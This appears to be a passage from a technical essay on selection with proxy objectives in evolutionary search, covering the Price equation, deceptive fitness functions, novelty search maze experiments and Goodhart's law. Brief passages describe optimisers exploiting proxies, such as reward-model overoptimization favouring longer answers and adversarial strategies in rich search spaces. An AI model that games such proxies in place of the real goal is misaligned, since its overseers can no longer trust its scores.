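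They then used this improved model to credit a fresh copy of the original model for intermediate steps. About half the steps now earned positive or negative credit, compared with none before. The copy still solved no large graphs, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The differences in score gave training a signal but did not lead to success. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports a case in which more frequent rewards lowered an agent's success rate.

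A similar mismatch occurs among coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that an agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of the agents it produces. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which responds to this by scoring each agent on the combined performance of all its descendants.

### Fly-bys and braking policies

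The fly-by and braking policies from the docking task give a numerical example of the harmful case. Suppose each type makes up half the population. The proxy, closest approach, gives fly-bys a fitness of 1.5 and braking policies 0.5. The probability $q$ that a policy's child docks is 0 for fly-bys and 0.01 for braking policies. Mutation never turns one type into the other, and a child that docks counts as a braking policy.

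Mean fitness is 1 and $\bar q$ is 0.005. The average of $wq$ is half of $0.5 \times 0.01$, or 0.0025, so the covariance is $0.0025 - 0.005 = -0.0025$. The expected share of successful children is then 0.25%, compared with 0.5% if parents were picked at random.

Repeating the calculation gives the following:

| Generation | Braking share | Mean fitness | Average $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
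| 1 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.40 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 1.46 | 0.036% |

Mean fitness rises at every step while the chance of a successful child falls. The rise follows from the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Without mutation, mean fitness grows by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which is $0.25/1$ in the first step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that this growth continues until only the fittest type is left, though mutation can remove the guarantee. In this example, selection without mutation therefore leaves only the type that cannot produce a success.

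If one random policy in a million docks, as in the earlier example of the bootstrap problem, random sampling overtakes this search by generation 9. More time would hardly help. A population of 100 can expect only about 0.4 successful children over the entire run, however long it lasts, so it has roughly two chances in three of never producing one. With parents picked at random, the same population would have a better than 90% chance of a success within five generations. (Both figures ignore random fluctuations in the shares.)

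Selection by cut-off would be harsher. If the search bred only from the better-scoring half, every braking policy would disappear in one generation.

Even if a child policy docked, selection would not favor it, because closest approach ranks a docked craft below a fly-by. Success would then vary within the population, but it would covary negatively with fitness, so selection would tend to remove it. The designer would have to test for success separately and save any policy that passed.

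Final distance ranks the braking craft first. Swapping the two fitness values to match this ranking raises the braking share to 75%, then 90%, then 96.4%, and the average $q$ to 0.75%, 0.9% and 0.96%. Selection alone cannot raise the average above 1%, because it can only favour values of $q$ that some policy already has. For further improvement, mutation has to produce parents with a higher $q$.

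A proxy can also change from helpful to harmful during a run. In a first generation of random policies, most craft may drift off into space. Those that come near the target probably have a higher $q$ than the rest, so closest approach has a positive covariance with $q$. Once every craft reaches the target, differences in score may come mainly from speed, and the covariance can turn negative. Mirmomeni and colleagues saw selection on a trait reverse direction in this way within a single experiment.

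### The same result for an evolution strategy

An evolution strategy has no population of types whose shares could grow or shrink, but its update is also a covariance. The weights in the ES update sum to zero, so the formula is equivalent to

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t = \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,\epsilon)}{s},$$

where $F$ is the score, $\epsilon$ the perturbation and $s$ the standard deviation of the scores. Each parameter moves according to how its own perturbations varied with the score. If all the scores are equal, every covariance is zero and there is no direction to move in.

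The three cases for a proxy carry over too. Let $S(\theta)$ be the chance that a random perturbation of $\theta$ succeeds, and let $z$ be 1 for a perturbation that does. For Gaussian perturbations of size $\sigma$, the gradient of $S$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(z,\epsilon)/\sigma$. A small ES step therefore changes $S$ by about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma s}\;\mathrm{Cov}(F,\epsilon)\cdot\mathrm{Cov}(z,\epsilon).$$

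The dot product is positive if the perturbations that raise the proxy resemble those that lead to success, and negative if they point the opposite way. When every perturbation in a batch fails, the search can estimate the covariance between perturbation and proxy but not between perturbation and success, so it moves $\theta$ without evidence of whether $S$ is rising or falling.

Some evolution strategies use only the order of the scores, not their values, so they need a rule for ties. *Population Control meets Doob's Martingale Theorems* (2020) analyses a search that breaks ties at random. On a plateau, where all scores are equal, selection is therefore random, so the search wanders and the expected logarithm of its step size stays the same. Larger steps, or fresh samples from elsewhere in the search space, can get it off the plateau.

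*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on CMA-ES, recommends stopping and reconsidering the objective when fitness is flat. One of its rules ends the run if the best score has not changed for $10 + \lceil 30n/\lambda\rceil$ generations, where $n$ is the number of parameters and $\lambda$ the number of offspring. With 34 parameters and 14 offspring, that is 83 generations, or 1,162 episodes at one episode per policy. The rule stops a search that selects on success and never finds any, but because it depends only on the score, it does not stop a search whose proxy keeps improving even if every policy fails.

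Reinforcement learning that compares attempts within a group stalls for the same reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because every attempt in every group failed. Its remedies include checking, before a run, that attempts at the same problem receive different scores.

### Why a flat success curve is ambiguous

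If the proxy is rising but success has stayed at zero, the search may be moving toward the threshold for success or away from it.

Take policies that always reach the 10 m line and differ only in their speed there, which must be 0.2 m/s or less. Let each child's speed differ from its parent's by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The chance of a successful child is then:

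| Parent's speed at the 10 m line | $q$ | Expected successes among 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | about $6\times10^{-16}$ | practically none |
| 0.8 m/s | about $10^{-9}$ | 0.000001 |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 0.4 m/s | 2.3% | 23 |

A search that slows its craft from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s has made half the reduction needed to reach the speed limit and raised $q$ by a factor of about 50 billion. With 1,000 children per generation, it still typically needs about 30 generations at that speed to produce one success. At 0.4 m/s, it gets 23 successes per generation. A search whose craft sped up from 0.6 to 1.0 m/s would probably show the same success count of zero throughout. Closest approach could improve in both runs, because a craft can learn to aim better while slowing down or speeding up.

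Prakash and Buvanesh observed both outcomes when they trained their model on equal mixtures of the ten-branch graphs and easier ones. Average reward over a mixture was, in effect, a proxy for success on the hard graphs. When the easy graphs had either two branches of five nodes or five branches of two nodes, reward rose to about 0.5 and stopped there, and the model never solved a hard graph. When the easy graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones.

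Easy graphs made up half of each mixture, so solving them alone could raise the average reward to 0.5. Below that level, a rising reward did not show whether the model was also learning to solve the hard graphs. Its written reasoning showed that, after training with two-branch graphs, it often explored only two branches before answering, even when there were ten. After training with two-node paths, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. Both methods earned reward on the easy graphs but could not solve the hard ones.

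### Rare rewards and absent rewards

Evolution strategies have a reputation for coping well when rewards are rare. Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues (2022), in *Policy search with rare significant events*, tested this by comparing CMA-ES with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their agent meets potential partners one at a time and has to choose one to cooperate with. At each step the partner is open to cooperation with probability $p$, and otherwise refuses whatever the agent does. Both sides announce an investment and then decide whether to accept. The first agreement ends the episode and pays the agent

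$$5x + 5y - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

where $x$ is its own investment and $y$ is its partner's. A willing partner accepts only an agent that invests at least as much as it does. The best possible payoff is 50, which the agent gets by investing 10 and waiting for a partner who also invests 10.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran each method 24 times for 200,000 episodes at each of four values of $p$. They tested PPO with a small network of 33 parameters and a large one of 133,894. When every partner was willing, the methods had similar median payoffs: 47.6 for CMA-ES, 47.0 for PPO with the large network and 45.6 for PPO with the small one. CMA-ES converged fastest, though four of its 24 runs ended below 40. When only one partner in ten was willing, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO fell to 35.7 with the large network and 24.9 with the small one.

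CMA-ES uses only the total reward for an episode, and meetings with unwilling partners add nothing to it. Episodes were longer when willing partners were rarer, so an agent could expect to meet up to 100 willing partners at any value of $p$. PPO learned from batches of 4,000 steps. At $p = 0.1$, only about 400 of those steps involved a willing partner, and the rest gave zero reward for any action.

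Many of the small-network PPO policies at $p = 0.1$ ended up accepting any partner. By the payoff formula, such an agent can average at most about 28 points, which it reaches by investing 7.5. In a supplement to the 2021 preprint of the same work, Ecoffet and colleagues show PPO runs stuck at around 30 points, with fewer escaping as $p$ falls.

The result concerns events that are rare in time and does not extend to tasks in which every policy fails. Willing partners appear regardless of what the agent does, and even a poor policy can gain from one. An agent that invests 1 and accepts a partner who invests nothing earns 4.5 points, so scores can differ from the first generation. Ecoffet and colleagues note that their rare events eventually occur, whereas a reward that depends on the policy may never arrive. The reward for docking depends on the policy in this way.

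Results from language models are closer to the docking problem. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and a related method, GRPO, on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Their smallest model solved 0.1% of the puzzles before training. ES raised this to 14.4%, while the other two methods reached between 0.3% and 0.5%. ES also did best on the six other models, even though they tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model and used the same ES setting for all of them.

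At a success rate of 0.1%, a policy solves about one puzzle in a thousand, which is enough for some perturbed copies to score higher than others.

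## Deception: when getting closer leads away from the goal

When a search selects on a deceptive proxy, its parents become less likely to produce a success even as their scores improve. Researchers studied deception in genetic algorithms long before they evolved neural networks at scale, and their definitions differ on which tasks count as deceptive.

### Competing definitions

David Goldberg first defined deception in 1987 for genetic algorithms with crossover, which makes a child by joining parts of two parents. According to the building-block hypothesis, such an algorithm finds small groups of genes that do well and combines them into larger groups. Goldberg called a problem deceptive if combining the small groups does not lead to the best solution.

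In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) replaced this definition with a broader one, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable amount of time. They wanted to draw attention to the fitness function, which many researchers had treated as a given while improving the algorithm.

The broader definition doesn't refer to genes or crossover, so it applies to any evolutionary search. But it depends on how long the experimenter is willing to wait, and it covers searches that fail for other reasons. A search that selects on success would count as deceived if no candidate ever succeeded, even though its fitness function would provide no gradient to follow. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) also gives a narrower definition, in which following the gradient of the fitness function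 leads to local optima. This definition excludes the bootstrap problem and is close to the sense in which a proxy can be deceptive.

Researchers have also disagreed about how much deception matters. Whitley concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those with some deception. Grefenstette, and separately Mitchell and colleagues, argued in 1992 that the field may have overemphasised it. Lehman and Stanley consider such disagreements natural, because no measure of difficulty is perfect and, in general, nobody can know how well an algorithm will do on a problem without running it. Other researchers have attributed the difficulty of problems to rugged landscapes, where neighbouring solutions have very different scores, or to wide plateaus, where all the scores are equal.

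Whether Whitley's conclusion holds depends partly on the definition of deception. For example, if a 50-bit string scores 1 when every bit is a one and 0 otherwise, any group of ones has a slightly higher average score than the same group with a zero in it. The small groups therefore combine correctly, and the problem is not deceptive in Goldberg's sense. A search is still almost certain to fail, because a million random strings have about one chance in a billion of including the right one. This example counts against Whitley's conclusion under Goldberg's definition, but if deception means that a reasonable search fails, the conclusion is true almost by definition.

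### The five-bit trap

The standard small example of deception is the trap function. A candidate is a string of five bits, and the task is to set all of them to one. A string with five ones scores 5. Any other string scores 4 minus its number of ones.

Suppose each child is a copy of its parent, except that each bit has a one-in-five chance of flipping. The table gives the chance that a child consists of five ones.

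| Ones in the parent | Number of such strings | Score | Chance that a child succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 8% |

Only a successful string can get the top score, so the score is not misspecified. Among the failures, however, scores rise with distance from success, so a string one bit away has the worst score and the string farthest away has the best. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and the chance of a successful child is negative.

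A search that flips one bit at a time and keeps improvements removes ones from any string that has three or fewer. It stops at all zeros, where flipping any single bit lowers the score. From there, a child succeeds only if all five bits flip at once, which happens once in 3,125 attempts. A random string succeeds once in 32 attempts, so success is about 98 times less likely from all zeros than from a random string.

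The trap is also deceptive in Goldberg's sense. The value of a group of bits is the average score of all strings that contain it:

| Bits fixed | Average if all are zeros | Average if all are ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A group of zeros does better than a group of ones at every size, and no mixture of the two beats it. An algorithm that assembled the best small groups would therefore build the string of all zeros.

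With five bits this hardly matters, since a program can try all 32 strings. Joining ten traps end to end gives about $10^{15}$ possible 50-bit strings, with a maximum score of 50 and a score of 40 for all zeros. If it were known which bits belonged together, a search could still solve each trap separately, with at most 320 attempts in total. Some evolutionary algorithms are designed to learn such groupings. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods still get all their information from the fitness function, so they gain little if it is uninformative enough.

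Whether a proxy is deceptive depends on how the search mutates candidates as well as how it scores them. A mutation that inverted the whole string would turn all zeros into all ones in a single step, so the search would no longer get stuck in the trap.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley proposed removing the goal from selection altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a policy for behaving differently from earlier ones. It keeps the rest of the evolutionary algorithm and changes only the score:

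1. The designer chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that summarises what a policy did during an episode. For a robot in a maze, this can be the position where it stopped.
2. The program runs every policy and records its description.
3. For each policy $x$, it finds the $k$ most similar descriptions, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. The novelty score is the average distance to them:

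$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

4. The policies with the highest novelty become parents.
5. If a policy's novelty exceeds a threshold, its description enters the archive permanently.
6. A separate test checks whether any policy has reached the goal. The result ends the run but does not affect selection.

Suppose four robots stop within a unit or two of one another in a dead end 20 units from the goal, and a fifth stops in an empty corner 110 units from the goal. The fifth robot ranks last by distance to the goal but first by novelty with $k = 3$, because its three nearest neighbours are all far away, while each of the other robots has three close by. Its offspring will tend to stop in the same corner, which becomes less novel as they accumulate. The archive keeps the corner's novelty score low even after these robots have left the population, so the search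 is less likely to return there.

A walking robot shows why rewarding novelty might produce useful behavior. Early policies fall over. Selecting for distance travelled favors the robot that falls farthest, which may have nothing to do with walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling, and once it has found the easy ones, a policy has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

### The 2011 maze experiment

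Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot with six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that indicate the rough direction of the goal. A neural network converts the readings into turning and driving forces. The robot has a fixed time to get through the maze and succeeds if it finishes within 5 units of the goal.

They compared three ways of scoring the robots. Fitness was the final straight-line distance to the goal, subtracted from a constant to keep scores positive. Novelty used the robot's final position as its behaviour description. As a control, some runs gave every robot a random score. All three used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. The population was 250, and each run was limited to 250,000 evaluations.

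The medium map has dead ends near the goal, but a robot can get past them by weaving. On the hard map, the robot has to pass through areas much farther from the goal before reaching it. A third map is the hard map with two walls removed, so that robots can drive out into open space.

| Map | Fitness | Random selection | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
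| Hard, unenclosed | 2 of 100 | not tested | 5 of 100 |

On the medium map, novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average to find a solution, and fitness took 56,334. On the hard map, novelty search took 35,109 in the runs that succeeded. (A later passage of the paper gives fitness four successes on the hard map instead of three, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

Selecting for final distance was clearly useful on the medium map, where it succeeded in every run and random selection succeeded in about half. On the hard map it was no better than random selection. The formula, the robot and the algorithm were the same on both maps, so a proxy's record on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on a similar task with the walls in different places. The hard-map result is also weaker than the trap function result, because three successes with distance against four with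 random selection do not show that distance did worse than chance.

Novelty search succeeded partly because walls enclosed the maze. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) lists the hard map as 200 by 200 units, so the circle that counts as success covers about 1/500 of the floor. A search that spreads its robots evenly over the floor will soon put one there. When Lehman and Stanley opened the map to the outside, robots could earn novelty by stopping at ever more distant points beyond the maze, without learning anything about it. Novelty search then failed in 95 of 100 runs, and its small lead over fitness-based search was not statistically significant.

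They also varied the behaviour description on the closed hard map. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route instead of one made no significant difference, although it gave the description 400 dimensions. Making the description coarser also had a limited effect. In the worst case, which divided the map into a four-by-four grid and counted robots in the same square as identical, the search took about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times the original figure.

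One change, using the fitness score itself as the behaviour description, did seriously hurt the search. A robot then counted as novel if its distance from the goal was unusual, and the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance from the goal were treated as the same, even if one was in a dead end and the other was on the route. A four-by-four grid separates those two robots, although it contains little information.

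### Later maze experiments

The maze became a standard test, and later experiments mostly found the same pattern. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler algorithm than NEAT, with a fixed-size network and random noise as the only mutation. It compared final distance and novelty with its own method, Sugar Search, which scatters small rewards at random over the map. Only the first robot to collect each reward gets credit, so robots that go where others have been earn nothing, although the program never measures novelty. All three methods solved the medium map in all 50 runs.

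Gravina and colleagues tested surprise search, which rewards a policy for deviating from the search's predicted next step. The program groups the robots' final positions in each of the last two generations, draws a line from each earlier group to its successor and extends the line one step. A robot's score is its distance from the nearest predicted points. Unlike novelty search, surprise search can reward returning to a place robots visited long ago.

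Both groups added harder mazes. The first row and the super-hard map below come from Herel and colleagues, and the last two mazes come from Gravina and colleagues.

| Maze | Runs | Final distance | Novelty | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 0 | 23 | 35 (Sugar Search) |
| Super-hard | 50 | 0 | 14 | 24 (Sugar Search) |
| Very hard | 100 | 0 | 85 | 99 (surprise search) |
| Extremely hard | 100 | 0 | 48 | 67 (surprise search) |

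Searches that used final distance as the objective never solved any of them. Novelty search did much better but was less reliable than in 2011. With the simpler algorithm, it succeeded in fewer than half of its runs on the hard map.

Gravina and colleagues also plotted the distance score over time on the original hard map. They defined this score as 300 minus the robot's final distance from the goal, so a robot needs 295 to succeed. The average best score reached about 260 at the very start of the run and then stopped improving. The search had found the dead end about 40 units from the goal and stayed there.

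Their results for the medium map show how much the broad definition of deception depends on the budget. Final distance failed in 29 of 100 runs there, but in none in 2011. The newer runs stopped after 75,000 evaluations (300 generations of 250 robots), while the 2011 runs could use more than three times as many.

People designed all of these mazes to be deceptive, so the results don't show how common deception is. Gravina and colleagues got a better idea by testing the methods on 60 randomly generated mazes, with 50 runs per method on each. Novelty search succeeded more often than final distance on 40% of the mazes, less often on 15%, and tied on the rest. Surprise search beat final distance on 56% and lost on 5%. Ignoring the goal was still better on average, but by a much smaller margin than 39 runs to 3.

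Lehman and Stanley ran a larger test of this kind with 360 random mazes, evolving small programs instead of neural networks. They measured a maze's difficulty by the length of its shortest route, which ranged from 10 to 100 steps. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than fitness or random selection, and it benefited more from extra generations. But all three methods did worse as the routes grew longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes longer than 80 steps.

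### Walking robots and swarms

Mazes may suit novelty search unusually well, because the behaviour description and the goal are both positions. Lehman and Stanley therefore also evolved a two-legged walking robot with hips that turned about two axes and knees that bent about one. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. An episode ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell. Fitness was the square of the distance travelled, and the behaviour description recorded the robot's displacement from its starting point once per second.

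Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 m on average, compared with 2.88 m for fitness-based search. The best single gait covered 13.7 m with novelty and 6.8 m with fitness. About 80% of novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40% of fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that begins to swing its legs rhythmically tends to fall at first, so selection for fitness eliminates it in favour of one that lunges forward.

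Fitness in this experiment measured the actual goal, which was to walk as far as possible, yet selecting on it did worse than ignoring it. The comparison was not quite even, because the behaviour description recorded the whole course of the walk and fitness used only its end. Lehman and Stanley reply that adding information about the whole course to fitness would have favoured a particular style of walking.

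Gomes and colleagues found a clear case of deception in a swarm of five robots that had to share one charging station. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units per second standing still or 10 at full speed. An episode lasted 250 seconds, so every robot had to recharge to survive, but the station held only one at a time. Fitness was 0.9 times the share of robots alive at the end, plus 0.1 times the swarm's average energy over the episode as a fraction of the maximum.

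The energy term was added to avoid the bootstrap problem, because only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end. But a robot can raise its average energy by not moving. One that drives at full speed without finding the station runs out of energy after 100 seconds, while one that stands still lasts 200. If the whole swarm stands still, the energy term rises from 0.02 to 0.04. This gain is tiny compared with the 0.18 that a single survivor would add, but it is available from the first generation, and a robot that stands still rarely finds the station.

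Selection on fitness came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs. In another 10, it never produced a controller that consistently kept even one robot alive. Some of the poor runs ended with swarms that barely moved. In others, the first robot to find the station stayed there until the end while the rest ran out of energy.

Novelty search did well on the same task with behaviour described by two numbers, the share of robots that survived and the average energy of those still alive. Four or five robots survived in its best solutions. When Gomes and colleagues added the robots' average speed and their distance from the station, the results became significantly worse. The search could now find new behaviour just by combining different speeds and distances, and in almost all the regions of behaviour space it explored, at most one robot survived.

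They also tested a task that was not deceptive, in which seven robots had to gather in one place. Selecting for fitness, based on the robots' average distance to the centre of the group, produced good solutions in all but one run. Novelty search with the best of three descriptions reached similar scores. It also found strategies that fitness-based selection did not, such as following the walls until the robots met. Robots that head for the walls move apart at first, which lowers their fitness.

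### Larger networks

Deception also affects much larger networks than the small ones used in these experiments. Such and colleagues trained a network of more than four million parameters on the hard maze, giving it an overhead image instead of sensor readings. Their genetic algorithm got stuck in a dead end when it selected on distance but found the goal when it selected on novelty. An evolution strategy that selected on distance also failed.

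Two reinforcement-learning methods, DQN and A2C, also failed when rewarded at every step for getting closer to the goal. Methods that learn from each step can use shaping rewards that cancel out when summed over an episode, but here the step-by-step rewards still led the robot into the dead ends.

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined novelty with an ES. They kept the usual update but weighted each perturbation by novelty instead of the episode's reward. They tested it on a simulated humanoid controlled by a network of about 167,000 parameters, and used the humanoid's final position as the behaviour description. In one version of the task, they rewarded forward distance and put a small three-sided enclosure in front of the starting point. The humanoid could get far only by walking around the enclosure.

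They compared four methods over 10 runs each. One selected on reward, one on novelty, and a third on both, weighted equally. The fourth began with reward alone and shifted 5% of the weight to novelty whenever 50 generations passed without a new best score, then shifted it back after an improvement. The table gives the median reward of the best policies. The two tasks use different reward scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

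| Task | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with enclosure | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Humanoid in open space | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |

When the enclosure was present, the agent trained by reward-only ES walked into it and got stuck in every run. Reward alone did better than novelty alone on the task without the enclosure. The adaptive mix did well on both tasks because it used novelty only once the reward had stopped improving. This safeguard does not help if the proxy keeps improving while every policy fails, because the search then shifts no weight to novelty.

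The adaptive mix can also react too slowly. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air. The reward-only ES learned to stay at the bottom shooting fish until the air ran out, for a median score of 960. Surfacing sacrifices points at first but allows a much longer game. The equal mix learned to surface and scored 2,329.7, while the adaptive mix was still at 960 when training ended. The adaptive mix solved the problem once Conti and colleagues adjusted its weight every 10 generations instead of every 50.

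For Atari, they described behaviour by the contents of the game's memory at every step, which nobody had designed for that purpose. Selecting for novelty alone scored lower than selecting for reward alone in nine of 12 games and higher in two. In the remaining game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, every version of the method scored zero. A search can keep finding new memory states indefinitely without earning points.

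### Are objectives themselves at fault?

Lehman and Stanley argue from such results that the steps leading to an ambitious goal usually do not resemble the goal, so rewarding resemblance eliminates them. The problem gets worse as the goal becomes more ambitious. On this view, a cleverer algorithm does not help, because the problem is selecting for an objective at all.

Some evidence of deception comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Users produced recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, mostly from ancestors that looked like something else. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) reports an attempt to evolve some of these pictures again, using the same algorithm with the finished picture as its target. Users had reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations,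 but twenty automated runs of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

The two searches had different tasks. Picbreeder users could publish any picture that turned out well, while the automated runs had to find one particular picture. Lehman and Stanley note that users often fail when they set out to evolve a specific kind of image. Someone who needs a docking controller also has a specific target, as the automated runs did, so an interesting controller for some other purpose will not do.

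A simpler explanation for the maze results is that straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress in a maze. Woolley and Stanley tested this by placing waypoints along the correct route and giving robots credit for each one they passed, plus partial credit for approaching the next. On the hard map, search with this fitness function found a solution in 26,954 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search, a difference well within the variation between runs. Search using straight-line distance succeeded in only four of 30 runs. Because the waypoint search pursued an objective just as directly, the distance measure caused those failures, rather than the use of an objective.

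Placing waypoints requires knowing the route, and the original experiment was about what to do without that knowledge. Novelty search didn't need to know the route, but critics can reply that it needed another kind of knowledge, because someone had to decide that a robot's final position was what mattered. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an informative behaviour description injects domain knowledge, just as choosing a reward function does. The experiments support this. In closed mazes, novelty search did well when the description was a position and poorly when it was the distance to the goal. In the swarm, it did best when the description consisted of almost the same quantities as the fitness function.

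One of the two kinds of knowledge is easier to obtain, however. Gomes and colleagues point out that the designer of a behaviour description has to know which features matter, but not how they affect fitness or in what order they must evolve. Sugar Search requires even less knowledge, though it still assumes that the robot's location is the feature that matters.

Lehman and Stanley also answer the objection that novelty is just another objective. They use "objective" to mean a description of a fixed region that the search should move towards, whereas novelty depends on what the search has already found and keeps changing. The distinction is fair, but novelty is still not neutral about the task, because the behaviour description determines which differences count. The unenclosed maze shows what happens when most of those differences are irrelevant. In their main paper, they are more cautious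 and warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than searching for an objective.

Docking would resemble the unenclosed maze. The craft can go anywhere within 800 m of the target, and the 10 m docking zone takes up about one part in 512,000 of that volume. If the behaviour description were the final position, the search could keep finding new positions almost indefinitely, and it could not distinguish a crash from a docking at the same point. A better description might be the craft's closest distance to the target and its speed at that moment, because a slow arrival would then count as new even after thousands of fast ones.

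To choose that description, the designer has to know that speed matters, and someone who knows that could also add a speed penalty to the fitness function. But a penalty needs a weight, and the wrong weight can make the proxy deceptive, as in the earlier docking example. With novelty search, the designer still has to scale speed against distance to compare behaviours, but does not have to decide how much distance to give up for a slower approach.

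## How Goodhart's law applies to selection

Researchers often explain the failure of a proxy by Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, stated that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the auditing of British universities. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin had reworded the law in 1996, and Strathern made it popular.

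### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. It includes evolution among the pressures that can do this.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If each docking policy flies one episode from a random starting position, the top scorer is probably better than average but probably also had an easy start, so it will tend to do worse in its next episode. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

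In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and true success holds for ordinary scores but fails for extreme ones. Closest approach may behave this way in the docking task, identifying promising craft early in a run but favouring fast ones once every craft reaches the target. Sometimes the relationship fails because the designer's formula is too simple and fits only the range the designer observed. In other cases the process itself changes at some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings come out too low.

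Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with success but does not cause it. For example, successful docking controllers may fire their thrusters often near the target to brake. A designer who rewards thruster use near the target could get craft that fire opposing thrusters at the same time without slowing down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers of no higher quality.

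The two works disagree about whether selection alone can have this effect. Manheim and Garrabrant use the causal category only for interventions and put mistakes made under pure selection in the regressional and extremal categories. Evolution falls somewhere in between, because choosing parents is selection, but mutation also creates policies nobody has observed, including some that fire their thrusters without braking.

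Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, an outside team that supplies the first controllers for a docking search, and knows that the search ranks them by closest approach, could tune them for that score and neglect braking. A docking network with a few dozen parameters has no goals of its own, so this mechanism hardly applies to the policies, but it may matter more in searches over programs or large models. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that a rich enough search space is bound to contain some adversarial strategies. They expect the mechanisms to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

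*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification, arguing that the regressional category does not seem to be what the original law was about and that the adversarial one is too broad to be useful. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussions. Treating noise separately is still useful in evolutionary search, because a designer can reduce noise by running more episodes, but more episodes will not fix a proxy that omits something relevant, as closest approach omits speed.

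### When success never rises

People usually associate Goodhart's law with true performance that rises and then falls as optimization of a proxy continues. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly connected states. They drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. True performance fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

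Their explanation is geometric. A policy's total reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and those frequencies have limits. For example, suppose a robot can divide three minutes among sweeping, driving around and standing still. The true reward is one point per minute of sweeping. The proxy adds two points per minute of driving.

A search that starts with a motionless robot and always takes the steepest route up the proxy adds two minutes of driving for each minute of sweeping. The true reward rises until the three minutes are used up, with one minute of sweeping, two of driving and a proxy score of 5. After that, the search can improve the proxy only by replacing sweeping with driving, so the true reward falls. The search ends with three minutes of driving, a proxy score of 6 and a true reward of zero.

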